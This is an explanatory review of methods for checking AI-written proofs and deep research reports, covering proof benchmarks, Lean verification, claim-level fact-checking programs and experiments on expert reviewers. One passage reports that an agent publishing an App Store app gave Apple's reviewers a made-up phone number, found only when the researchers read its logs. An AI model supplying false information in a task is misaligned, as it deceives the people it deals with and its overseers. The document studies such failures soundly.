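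*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) relays the results of several systems on ten problems. A system called ProofCouncil had nine correct proofs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the problems, so three of its five submitted proofs were correct. A mathematician who receives a proof from Siege may care more about that 60% than about its score of three out of ten.

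These are among the more informative published results on long AI-written proofs, because the number of attempts is known, failures are counted, and the referees are independent of the developers. But they cover only ten problems, all with known solutions of at most twelve pages. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches into a single success rate, since the problems and the scoring changed. For the same reason, the difference between the batches is a poor measure of progress.

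The paper that relays the third-batch scores also reports a test of its own system on the same ten problems, in which a second language model compared the system's results with the published answers. The paper states that these grades compare statements and are not reviews of the proofs. Because a system can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, a "correct" from this check is weaker evidence than a "correct" from two or three referees.

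### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Developers can avoid much of this refereeing by having the system write its proof in the formal language Lean. The theorem and its proof are both computer code, so a small program called the kernel can check that every step follows from Lean's rules, the definitions in use and any axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) that the author has added. A reader still needs to confirm that the author added no improper axioms and didn't use "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author skip a step and triggers a warning. After those checks, a gap in the reasoning is extremely unlikely, however long the proof is.

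Somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one, and mistakes are easy to make. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Division by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions may prove an easier statement than the intended one. A theorem can also have a condition that nothing satisfies. The kernel would accept a proof that "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square", because there are no such numbers. In a theorem with a dozen technical conditions, it may be much harder to notice that no object meets all of them.

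An expert usually needs far less time to compare the formal statement with the informal one than to referee the proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof thousands. This saves less time when the statement relies on new definitions, since the expert has to check those too. The rest of the paper, such as its account of earlier work or its explanation of why the theorem matters, is ordinary prose that the kernel does not check.

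A result can be correct without being new. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published papers that already contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The literature search was useful, but the announcement had presented its results as discoveries. A proof checker couldn't have caught this mistake, because it only tests whether a proof is correct.

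The same difficulty arose with the First Proof problem whose proof nearly matched an existing one. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that nothing in mathematics is completely without precedent, and the article notes that judging originality is even harder than judging correctness. To confirm that a result is new, somebody has to search the literature, including work that uses different terminology. To give proper credit, the author also has to say which ideas came from whom, even if the final theorem is new. A published file of Lean code does not show whether the result is new or where its ideas came from.

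### Kosmos and open-world evaluations

Kosmos, a system from 2025, analyses a dataset and the scientific literature for hours before writing a report. Its developers reported that independent scientists judged about four-fifths of the statements they examined to be accurate. Statements that interpreted or combined findings were judged accurate considerably less often than statements about the data analysis or the literature. A report's main conclusions are often interpretations, so a reader who applied the overall figure to them would trust them too much.

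Many other long demonstrations produce something other than a report. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests in which an agent works for a long time on one realistic task, such as running a small shop or writing a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). The evaluators usually study a few runs closely instead of averaging over hundreds. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

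Kapoor and colleagues argue that such tests are valuable as early warnings. If an agent can do something once, under favourable conditions and at high cost, many people may soon be able to do it cheaply. The best run is the right evidence for this purpose, although it shows only that success is possible, not how often it happens. When testers can afford it, Kapoor and colleagues favour reporting the best result alongside either the success rate for a given budget or "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

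One survey of published demonstrations finds that the write-ups often come only from the people who ran the experiment, with little independent verification. Judging the output takes specialist knowledge and a lot of time. The logs are also hard to review, because a long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens and automated analysis may miss important events. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did. Without careful notes on each intervention, a headline can easily exaggerate the agent's independence.

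In their own test, the researchers asked an agent to build a small iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with only one avoidable intervention, when it lost track of where certain credentials were stored. The test cost about $1,000. Building the app accounted for only $25, and the agent spent most of the money repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. When the researchers read the logs, they found that the agent had given Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. Someone who checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a success and missed the false statement.

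Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators running such tests specify what they are trying to measure, document every intervention, analyse and release the logs, monitor the agent during the run, do trial runs first, and report the cost. These steps would answer many of the questions that the demonstrations above raise about selection and human help. But none of the six recommendations is to count the errors in the finished product. An evaluator could follow them all for a 40-page report and still not know how many of its claims are false, though other people could use the released logs to investigate.

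### Why so many demonstrations lack an error check

The best-documented reason is the time that checking takes. Huang and colleagues, who built the fact-checking benchmark discussed earlier, needed more than 400 hours of expert time to label 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds of labeling. At that rate, checking every claim in a 300-claim report would take 125 hours, or just over three working weeks. A single round would take less time, and many claims are easier to check than those in a specialist report. Even so, writing with AI can take much less time than checking. Beel and colleagues spent about three and a half hours of human work per paper, plus about $6 in language model fees.

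More money doesn't always solve the problem, because few people may be qualified to check the work. First Proof needed two or three specialists for each submission. Its organisers also had to find unpublished problems with solutions of a suitable length, which *First Proof* says takes substantial human effort. For the App Store test, by contrast, Apple's review process supplied part of the assessment for free.

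Developers also announce results before referees can check them. First Proof revealed its answers on a Saturday morning, and OpenAI posted its ten attempts the same day. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to examine the submissions properly. By then, news coverage had repeated OpenAI's estimate of six likely successes. A developer that waited for the referees would have had a more reliable number but would have missed the time when public attention was highest.

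Published demonstrations also lack an agreed format for reporting errors. Kapoor and colleagues note that groups running similar tests can produce results that can't be compared. Even First Proof changed its scoring between batches. A developer that publishes an error rate has to choose what counts as a claim and what counts as an error, and strict definitions may make its system look worse than a competitor's. Beel and colleagues propose that AI-written papers come with standard research logs, including prompts, code changes and abandoned experiments. These logs would help outsiders check a paper, but someone would still have to read them.

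These obstacles are documented, but the role of commercial incentives is mostly inferred. No developer discussed here has said it withheld an error rate because the number was bad. Disclosure theory gives a reason to suspect that this sometimes happens, and a company seeking customers or investors has an obvious interest in showing its best work. But several developers have volunteered unflattering facts. Yamada and colleagues reported the overlap that the reviews they reprint don't mention, Miyai and colleagues published a whole report on their system's failures, and OpenAI released the First Proof attempts it didn't trust.

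Cost also can't explain every omission. Developers, who already have the files, could count how many drafts a system wrote and say who selected the published one and why with almost no effort. A check doesn't have to cover every claim. At 25 minutes each, an expert could check a random sample of 50 claims in about 21 hours, a small expense for a company that is spending far more on building and advertising the system.

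## Claim-by-claim checks of AI-written reports

An expert who needs 25 minutes for each claim can't check thousands of reports, so researchers have built programs that use a search engine and a language model instead. These programs split a text into claims, look for evidence on each one, and report the share that the evidence supports. Researchers developed the method for simple facts, such as a person's birthplace. It works less well on long research reports, where the evidence for a single sentence may be spread across several papers.

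### The procedure on one sentence

Suppose a report on the history of science contains this passage (invented, with a deliberate mistake in the second sentence):

"Marie Curie moved from Warsaw to Paris in 1891. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, won the 1911 prize in Medicine, and should inspire every young scientist."

To check the second sentence, a program first extracts its claims: she shared the physics prize, she won the medicine prize, and she should inspire young scientists. It then uses the rest of the passage to restore the context the claims lost in extraction. For example, "She won the 1911 prize in Medicine" is a poor search query, so the program rewrites it as "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Medicine".

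Next, the program drops the claim about inspiration because it is an opinion. It searches the web or an encyclopedia for each of the other two and gives the results to a language model, which should find that Curie shared the physics prize but that her 1911 prize was in chemistry. The model labels the claim about the shared prize "supported" and the claim about the 1911 prize "unsupported". Finally, the program calculates the percentage of claims labeled "supported", which is 50% for this sentence.

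Any of these steps can go wrong. If the program keeps the opinion, it will find no evidence and mark the writer down. If the search fails, a true claim will look unsupported. And if the program overlooks a claim at the start, no later step will catch the omission.

The score also depends on how finely the program splits the text. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes an earlier program that split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: it is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. The writer gets credit four times for one piece of information.

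### What the score rewards

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the score that later programs adapted. They split a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and compare these with a source that readers trust, such as Wikipedia. If the text contains N claims and the source supports S of them, its score is

P = S / N

A model's score is the average of P over all the texts it wrote, excluding requests it declined. The formula weights every claim equally. It also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

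Because P doesn't measure how much a text covers, a model can raise its score by writing less or by adding trivial facts. If the Curie sentence also stated that she was a scientist and lived in Paris, its score would rise from 50% to 75% with the mistake still in it. Min and colleagues show a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. In their tests, ChatGPT declined 14% of biography requests, which presumably helped its score.

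A later program called SAFE added a term for recall, meaning how much of the expected content a text contains. The evaluator chooses a number K of supported claims that an adequate answer should have. Recall is then

R = min(S / K, 1)

and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If S is zero, the score is zero. If K is 30, a text with five claims, all supported, has P = 1 but R = 0.17, so it scores 0.29. A text with 40 claims, 36 of them supported, has P = 0.9 and R = 1, so it scores 0.95.

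Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to the same type of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs their program with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the test, since K rises when they write more. In Song and colleagues' test, a newer version of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 on average and an older one 56.0, largely because the newer one wrote about half as many sentences. They think it is debatable whether the longer answers deserved more credit.

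The recall term stops a model from raising its score by writing less, but adding trivial facts still helps until the text reaches K supported claims. The formula gives every supported claim equal weight, so a biography of Mary I could reach K with details of her education and household and still leave out how she became queen.

### From biographies to open questions

Min and colleagues tested their method on biographies of 183 people, which freelancers checked against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42% of the claims by InstructGPT, 58% by ChatGPT, and 71% by Perplexity, which could search the web. All three systems made more mistakes towards the end of a biography, although the biographies averaged only about 110 to 155 words. One possible reason is that early mistakes lead to later ones, which would be a greater problem in a 40-page report.

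The human check cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automated version. One version estimated a score of 58.7% for ChatGPT's biographies, almost the same as the human figure of 58.3%, because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. Another version, which used ChatGPT as the checker, was more accurate on individual claims, but its estimate was 65% because most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported claims. A program can therefore estimate the average error rate of many texts well and still be unreliable at identifying which claims are wrong.

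SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, searched Google instead of Wikipedia to check other subjects. It also rewrote vague claims and tried to remove irrelevant ones. Song and colleagues found that SAFE removed some checkable claims and kept others that nobody could check, such as the comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. Their program, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that someone could verify. It reads up to three sentences before each sentence and one after it to replace pronouns with names. Annotators preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

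VeriScore judges each claim from up to ten Google search results, using only the title and short extract that Google displays for each page. To find out how well this works, Song and colleagues asked people to judge 320 claims from the same extracts. The annotators found 55% of the claims supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore merges the last two groups into "unsupported", so the search results neither confirmed nor refuted about 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample, and many of those may have been true.

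### Checking claims against their citations

In a simpler check, a language model compares each claim to the page it cites and judges only whether the page supports the claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, then reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support. The average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, so readers can work out all three shares from the two reported numbers.

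| System | Claim-source pairs per report | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 109 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 117 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 78 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's system had the largest share of citations that fully supported the claim and the largest share that gave no support. Gemini's system had the smallest share of both. Both shares matter when choosing a system. A reader who wants to quote a report directly may prefer OpenAI's, while one who mainly worries about citations unrelated to the claim may prefer Gemini's.

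To test the language model's scores, Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports. The average difference between the model's score for a report and the experts' was 0.29, on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the researchers had revised the model's instructions until its scores came close to those same experts' scores, so the difference could be larger for new reports. As with the biographies, agreement on a report's average doesn't show that the model judged each claim correctly.

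Measured citation accuracy can vary widely between studies. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested several systems on 100 research tasks with detailed instructions. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research reached 66% and Gemini's system 57%, close to the figures above. Perplexity's reached only 5%, compared with 56% in the study by Fan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their more demanding tasks explain the low scores. The rules for judging support and how the researchers accessed the system may also have mattered. Because the reason for the difference is uncertain, neither figure can be assumed to apply to Perplexity's reports in general.

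The presence of a citation may reveal very little about whether a sentence is supported. In the biographies that Perplexity wrote for the 2023 study, 36.0% of supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6% of unsupported ones.

### Claims without a citation

DEER, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, also checks uncited claims if it can trace them to an earlier citation. In one example, a sentence about the efficiency of solar cells cites a source, and the next sentence explains the result. DEER checks both against that source. The passage then claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. It gives no source for this, so DEER labels the claim unsourced and doesn't verify it, although a careful reader would probably want to check that claim first.

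Han and colleagues compared each step with expert labels. The program they chose for large-scale use found 91% of the claims the experts identified. It was worse at deciding which claims were checkable, with an F1 score of 79%. (F1 combines the share of relevant items the program finds with the share of its selections that are relevant.) When it judged whether the evidence supported a claim, its F1 score was 87%. This last step costs about $0.95 per thousand claims, because the program only compares each claim with pages the report already cites.

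The benchmark includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are newer than the systems in the other comparisons here. Without web search, the default versions of the four models scored between 1.1 and 2.3 out of 10 on a combined measure of claim accuracy and citation quality. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 5.6, while OpenAI's deep research system scored highest, at 7.0. A model that can't search has to recall its sources from memory, and a true claim counts as unsupported if the cited page doesn't confirm it, so the low scores without search don't show that most of the claims were false.

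DeepResearchEval, by Wang and colleagues, goes further by checking claims against the open web whether or not they have citations. It divides a report into parts and extracts statements about numbers, dates, events, places and people. An agent then searches the web in up to 30 steps, with the surrounding text and the original task as context, and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The report's score is the share of all extracted statements that are labeled right.

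Among the nine commercial systems, whose reports date from August to November 2025, the average share of statements labeled right ranged from 59% for Perplexity to 82% for Manus. The share labeled wrong ranged from 4% for Manus to 15% for Perplexity. For every system, the agent left more statements unsettled than it labeled wrong. The agent found evidence against only 15% of Perplexity's statements, so quoting 59% as Perplexity's accuracy would wrongly imply that 41% were false.

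These results also show why a recall term matters. Google's and DeepSeek's systems had almost the same share of right statements, 77% and 76%, but the average Google report contained 87 statements and the average DeepSeek report 25. With K set to 57, the median for the nine systems, F1@K calculated from these averages is about 0.87 for Google's system and about 0.47 for DeepSeek's. Whether the Google report is that much better depends on what the reader needed. It also contained more than twice as many wrong statements, about four compared with two.

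Four experts labeled 80 of the statements, and the program's labels matched theirs on 73%. Because the sample is small, the match rate across all statements could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 83%. An expert later re-examined 20 disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and sided with the program in 70% of them, which suggests that some of the program's apparent errors were mistakes by the human labelers. However, the program ran on GPT-5-mini, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.2, so the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

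### DeepFact-Eval and the comparison on 621 claims

In their fact-checking study, Huang and colleagues compared several of these programs on claims from deep research reports. They also introduced their own program, DeepFact-Eval, which reads documents instead of search extracts.

DeepFact-Eval starts by reading the whole report to work out what a claim means in context. It then writes several different search queries, retrieves documents, and has a language model summarise each one. Since a summary may omit the deciding detail, the program also writes follow-up questions for each document. For the claim that perseverance was the main factor in Duolingo users' listening scores, a summary might show only that perseverance was associated with better scores. A follow-up question could be how its effect compared with those of motivation and age. If the evidence is still insufficient, the program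 keeps searching until it has enough or its budget runs out. It then gives a verdict with reasons.

The test set had 621 claims from 15 reports in five fields. Each program had to label a claim as supported or unsupported, with inconclusive claims counted as unsupported. All programs in the table used the language model GPT-4.1 unless stated otherwise.

| Program | Accuracy | Share of supported claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
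|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% | not given |

The published figures imply that about 60% of the test claims were supported. A program that accepted every claim without checking would have been right about 60% of the time, more often than VeriScore or SAFE. The claims these two programs accepted were still more likely to be supported than the average claim, but the two programs rejected around six in ten of the supported claims.

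The programs rejected so many claims because they look for a short extract that confirms the whole claim. In a research report, the evidence for one sentence is often scattered across a paper, and if the search results don't show that evidence, the programs tend to answer "unsupported". Song and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2024. They tested the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The search extracts never mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so VeriScore rejected the claim, although nothing contradicted it.

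GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues turned into a fact-checker, made the opposite mistake. It accepted nearly every supported claim, but by the same arithmetic it also accepted roughly three quarters of the unsupported ones. According to Huang and colleagues, such agents accept evidence that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim. A larger search budget didn't help, because more documents are of little use if the agent doesn't check whether they support the claim's exact wording. The cost rose to $0.28 per claim, and accuracy fell slightly, to 68.3%.

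DeepFact-Eval was 83.4% accurate in its test. It accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims and rejected 12% of the supported ones. Suppose it checks a report with 300 claims, of which 30 are unsupported, and makes errors at the same rates. It will correctly flag about 23 of the 30, but it will also flag about 32 supported claims. More than half of its warnings will be wrong, and an evaluator who counts them will conclude that 18% of the claims are unsupported, when the true figure is 10%. The test claims may be harder than those in an ordinary report, so the program might do better in practice.

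The comparison may also favour DeepFact-Eval because the program helped to produce the labels. When it disagreed with an existing label, it could submit evidence to an expert, who decided whether to change the label. Experts saw arguments from DeepFact-Eval in two of the three rounds of revision, but none from VeriScore or SAFE. Huang and colleagues report that no competing program did better on the 143 test claims whose answers they already knew. On two older collections of claims, labelled without DeepFact-Eval, it agreed with the published labels 85% and 82% of the time. These results suggest that the program is reasonably accurate, but they don't show how much of its lead over the others comes from the labels.

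Checking 300 claims at $1.16 each costs about $350. Checking related claims in groups of ten, so that they share searches and documents, lowers the total to $63 but reduces accuracy to 76.3%. An evaluator could use the cheaper method to look for suspicious passages and the more expensive one to check the claims on which the conclusion depends. But an unsupported claim that the cheaper method accepts would then not get the more expensive check unless the conclusion depends on it.

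Huang and colleagues planted errors in some of the test claims. Of the claims they left unaltered, 27.0% were unsupported. The rate for a whole deep research report is probably lower, because they chose about 40 claims per report and deliberately favoured important and risky ones, while a whole report also contains many routine statements. The figure includes inconclusive claims, so the share that is actually false is smaller. It also relies on expert labels, and the next section describes how often experts missed errors before they saw a program's evidence.

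### Failures in about 1,000 reports

An error rate doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Zhang and colleagues created FINDER, a set of research tasks with 419 checklist items for what the reports should contain, and DEFT, a classification of failures. To develop DEFT, they had five language models describe what had gone wrong in about 1,000 reports by several systems, and merged the descriptions into 51 concepts. Three human experts then labeled samples of the material over three rounds and discussed their disagreements. The final version has 14 types of failure.

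The most common type was fabrication, at 19% of all failures, which covers terms, methods and references that sound professional but have no factual basis. Failure to gather enough outside information came next at 16%, followed by shallow analysis at 11%. Departing from the requested content or format and misunderstanding the request each accounted for a little under 11%. In another 9%, the agent didn't cross-check important or conflicting information.

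These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't mean that 19% of reports contained fabrications. A report can have several failures or none. Zhang and colleagues used a published formula to convert each system's number of failures into a score, so a reader can work back from the scores to the counts. For the group of failures that includes fabrication, repetition and poor organisation, this gives 29 failures over the 100 tasks for Gemini's system, 71 for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and 80 for Perplexity's system.

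Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, helped assign the failures, which may have benefited Google's system. Zhang and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of human experts for two other systems, using a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results averaged 0.82 and 0.85. This is good agreement, but neither system came from Google, so it doesn't rule out a bias towards Google's own reports.

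Many of these failures would not lower a report's score in a claim-by-claim check. Fabrication, missing cross-checks and the three types of mishandled information can produce false statements, and together they make up about 36% of the failures. Most of the others, such as shallow analysis or a misunderstood request, can occur even when every sentence in the report is true.

### What the method misses

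Checking the sentences in a report can't reveal what it leaves out, which can be a lot. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether research agents find the papers that experts cited in the same field. The best of seven agents found 21% of them. The best of three newer agents, tested later, found 25%, but the newer agents improved mainly by listing more papers, many of which the experts had not cited. An expert's bibliography isn't the only good one, so some of the missing papers may not have mattered.

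A report can also mislead by selecting true facts that all support the same conclusion. Suppose a city asks whether to build a tram line, and the report describes six cities where trams increased ridership but none where they didn't. Each description may be accurate and properly cited, so the report scores 100%. To catch the omission, a checker would have to treat the overall recommendation as a claim too, and search for evidence against it.

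Splitting a text can also hide faulty reasoning. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A program could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without finding any evidence that one strengthened the other. Checking the whole sentence preserves the connection, but longer claims are harder to verify and the results are more often inconclusive. Faulty reasoning is even harder to catch when the premises are on page 3 and the conclusion is on page 20, because each statement may pass its own check even though the conclusion doesn't follow.

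A checker may rely on the same mistaken source as the report. In the biographies from 2023, Perplexity wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for best debut director. The same claim appeared in Wikipedia's text, but a table there listed only one such award. Min and colleagues found the mistake because the text and the table didn't match. Without the table, a program that used Wikipedia as its source would have marked the claim as supported. Searching more widely helps when other sources are independent, but several websites may have copied the same error.

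Huang and colleagues also point out that programs such as theirs can only compare claims with existing literature and can't run new experiments. If an AI-written paper reports that its own method improved accuracy by 3%, no earlier publication can confirm the number. A checker needs the code and result files or has to repeat the experiment.

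## Experiments on human reviewers

Developers test fact-checking programs against labels from human experts, so the programs' scores depend on how many errors the experts miss. To measure this, researchers plant errors in a report, since nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary one. In the studies below, specialists working alone missed more than a quarter of the planted errors, and sometimes about three quarters.

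### The planted-error design

If an expert flags 12 claims in a report, the report may contain 12 errors or 40. To measure the expert's detection rate, a researcher can make some correct sentences false, mix them with unaltered ones, and calculate the share of altered sentences that the expert flags. A reviewer who flagged every sentence would have a perfect detection rate, so the researcher also needs to measure false alarms on claims known to be correct.

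Instead of the detection rate, many studies report agreement, which is how often two reviewers give a claim the same label. Agreement is easier to measure, but it can be high when both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose two reviewers read a report with 20 planted errors, and both catch the same eight. They agree on all 20, but their detection rate is 40%. In the pilot for their fact-checking study, Huang and colleagues also noticed that the second reviewer often deferred to the first when her specialty was slightly different from the report's subject, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

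Planting an error takes far less work than checking a report, because the researcher only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. In one report on antibiotic resistance, for example, Huang and colleagues swapped the citations in a sentence that credited one finding to a 2025 paper and another to a 2012 paper. Both papers are about resistance genes in soil, so the altered sentence looks plausible to anyone who doesn't open them.

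The measured detection rate applies only to errors like the planted ones. A clumsy edit may be easier to notice than a real mistake, and a swapped citation may be harder to notice than most errors. Huang and colleagues tried to make their planted errors realistic by basing them on the taxonomy described earlier.

### Specialists working alone

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in their field for the main study, after a pilot in which more senior researchers were often less attentive to fine details. The fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. The test set had 15 reports, three per expert, so there were apparently only five experts.

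Each expert wrote six research questions about subjects she knew well. Three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, each answered two of the questions. The expert then picked the report from each system that she felt most confident checking, and labeled a sample of about 40 claims from it, most of them important or risky. A claim counted as risky if an automatic checker had marked it as doubtful.

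About a quarter of the claims had known answers, and the researchers aimed for four unsupported claims for each supported one. They made the unsupported claims by planting errors. For the supported claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, had a language model compare each with its source, and then checked the result themselves. Experts knew that the material contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. When the researchers later revealed the known-answer claims, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels, so faulty test claims can explain very few of the mistakes.

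Working alone, the experts correctly labeled 87 of the 143 known-answer claims in the final test set (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence in their labels. Because 120 of the claims were unsupported, marking every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, but the experts didn't know the proportions and were trying to judge each claim on its evidence.

The published accuracy combines missed errors with false alarms, so it gives only a range for the share of planted errors the experts caught. If they correctly accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%). If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 (73%). The true figure is probably nearer 53%, since the experts are unlikely to have rejected most of the supported claims.

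These conditions were favourable because the experts had chosen the questions and the reports, had an interface that took them straight to each claim, and checked about 40 claims per report instead of several hundred. The pilot suggests that people do worse with less help. Annotators concentrated well on the first few claims but made more mistakes as a session went on. A specialist in training language models by trial and error was slower and less accurate when checking a report on how such models retrieve documents, although both subjects belong to the same small field.

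### Letting experts judge a program's evidence

The experts then revised their labels in the rounds mentioned earlier, a procedure that Huang and colleagues call Audit-then-Score. When a fact-checking program, the "challenger", gives a different label, the expert compares its evidence with the reasoning behind the existing label and changes the label only if the program's evidence is stronger. The next round starts from the corrected labels and uses a better challenger.

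There were three such rounds. The first challenger was a general research agent built with SmolAgents, a software library, and the language model GPT-4.1. The second was DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, and the third was DeepFact-Eval with the stronger model GPT-5. The experts didn't know how good any of the challengers were. The researchers told the experts that both the programs' labels and the experts' own labels contained errors, and asked them to use their own judgment.

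Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The experts considered 621 claims at the start, then 361, 247 and 182 in the three rounds, which together took only about a third of their total time.

Huang and colleagues also published a table of how experts' answers changed. Its percentages match the first audit round, and with 143 claims they convert into these counts:

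| Expert alone | Program | Expert after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

The program was right about 73% of these claims, so experts who copied its answers would have done better than they did alone, but worse than the 80.4% they reached with its help. Experts changed their answers in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the program was right, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where they were right and the program was wrong, so they were evidently not just deferring to it.

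The expert corrected none of the 16 claims that both she and the program had got wrong. The two usually agreed on these claims, so she had little reason to look again. Even if she had settled every dispute correctly, she would have reached only 89% in this round. Doing better required a challenger that made different mistakes from hers.

Experts can still catch errors that a good program misses. One report stated that some researchers propose training special models to grade long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because the cited paper says an earlier study did this. The human checker looked up the earlier study and found that it had instead used existing language models as judges, so the cited paper had described it wrongly.

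### Doubts about the 90.9% figure

The experts saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group reread them without a program's evidence. Some of the improvement might come from rereading. The table gives a little evidence against this, since no expert moved from wrong to right in the first round unless the program was right. But experts had little reason to reconsider a claim that nobody had disputed, so this doesn't show how much careful rereading would help.

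The challenger also improved each time, so the study can't separate the effect of another round from the effect of a better program. Perhaps one round with the strongest challenger would have produced most of the gain. Huang and colleagues tested whether the human was necessary by having three programs judge one another's answers. Every pairing was more accurate than the judged program alone. A weak program judging a strong one did about as well as the reverse, which suggests that the available evidence matters more than who judges it.

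The most serious reason for doubt is that 84% of the known-answer claims were unsupported, so a reviewer could raise her score just by flagging more claims. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of wrong claims and accepts 70% of correct ones, while another flags 90% of claims whether or not they are true. The first would score 62% on this test and the second 77%. On a report where 10% of the claims are wrong, the first would be right 69% of the time and the second only 18%.

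General suspicion can't explain the whole improvement. To reach 130 correct answers, the experts must have accepted at least ten of the 23 supported claims. They ended up accepting 73% of the test claims that the researchers hadn't altered, so they weren't rejecting nearly everything. But the final score is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 89% to 100% and a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to 57%. A study with more supported claims, or one that reported the two kinds of mistake separately, could narrow these ranges.

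With only about five experts, the figures may also depend heavily on who took part. Huang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 15 reports, and found that the gain from the second audit round to the third was probably between 1.4 and 7.9 points, so it is unlikely that one or two unusual reports produced the whole gain. The resampling doesn't show how specialists in other fields would do.

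An evaluator with less expert time can still get much of the benefit. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the experts had ruled on only a random share of the disputes. Accuracy after three rounds would have been 89.5% with three quarters of the disputes and 76.2% with one quarter. Accepting a change only when a second program also agreed with it made little difference (90.2% instead of 90.9%).

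### Evidence and verdicts

The experts in these audits saw the program's verdict together with its evidence, so the study can't show which of the two changed their minds. The difference matters when designing a checking tool, because reviewers who see a green "supported" label may stop thinking, whereas they have to reach their own conclusion if they see only the relevant passages.

In a 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues, 80 crowd workers checked claims, some with search results and others with a language model's explanation of why a claim was true or false. People with the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they trusted the model too much when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this problem but didn't make people clearly more accurate than search results did. The claims were much simpler than those in a research report and the models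 were older, so specialists reading 2026 reports might respond differently.

Huang and colleagues hid the verdicts in two smaller checks of cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels in older datasets. For one dataset of scientific claims, they showed experts two sets of evidence and reasoning without saying which came from DeepFact-Eval. Of the 17 cases, the experts preferred the dataset's side in six and DeepFact-Eval's in four, and couldn't decide in seven. They apparently found it hard to choose between two plausible arguments without knowing where each came from.

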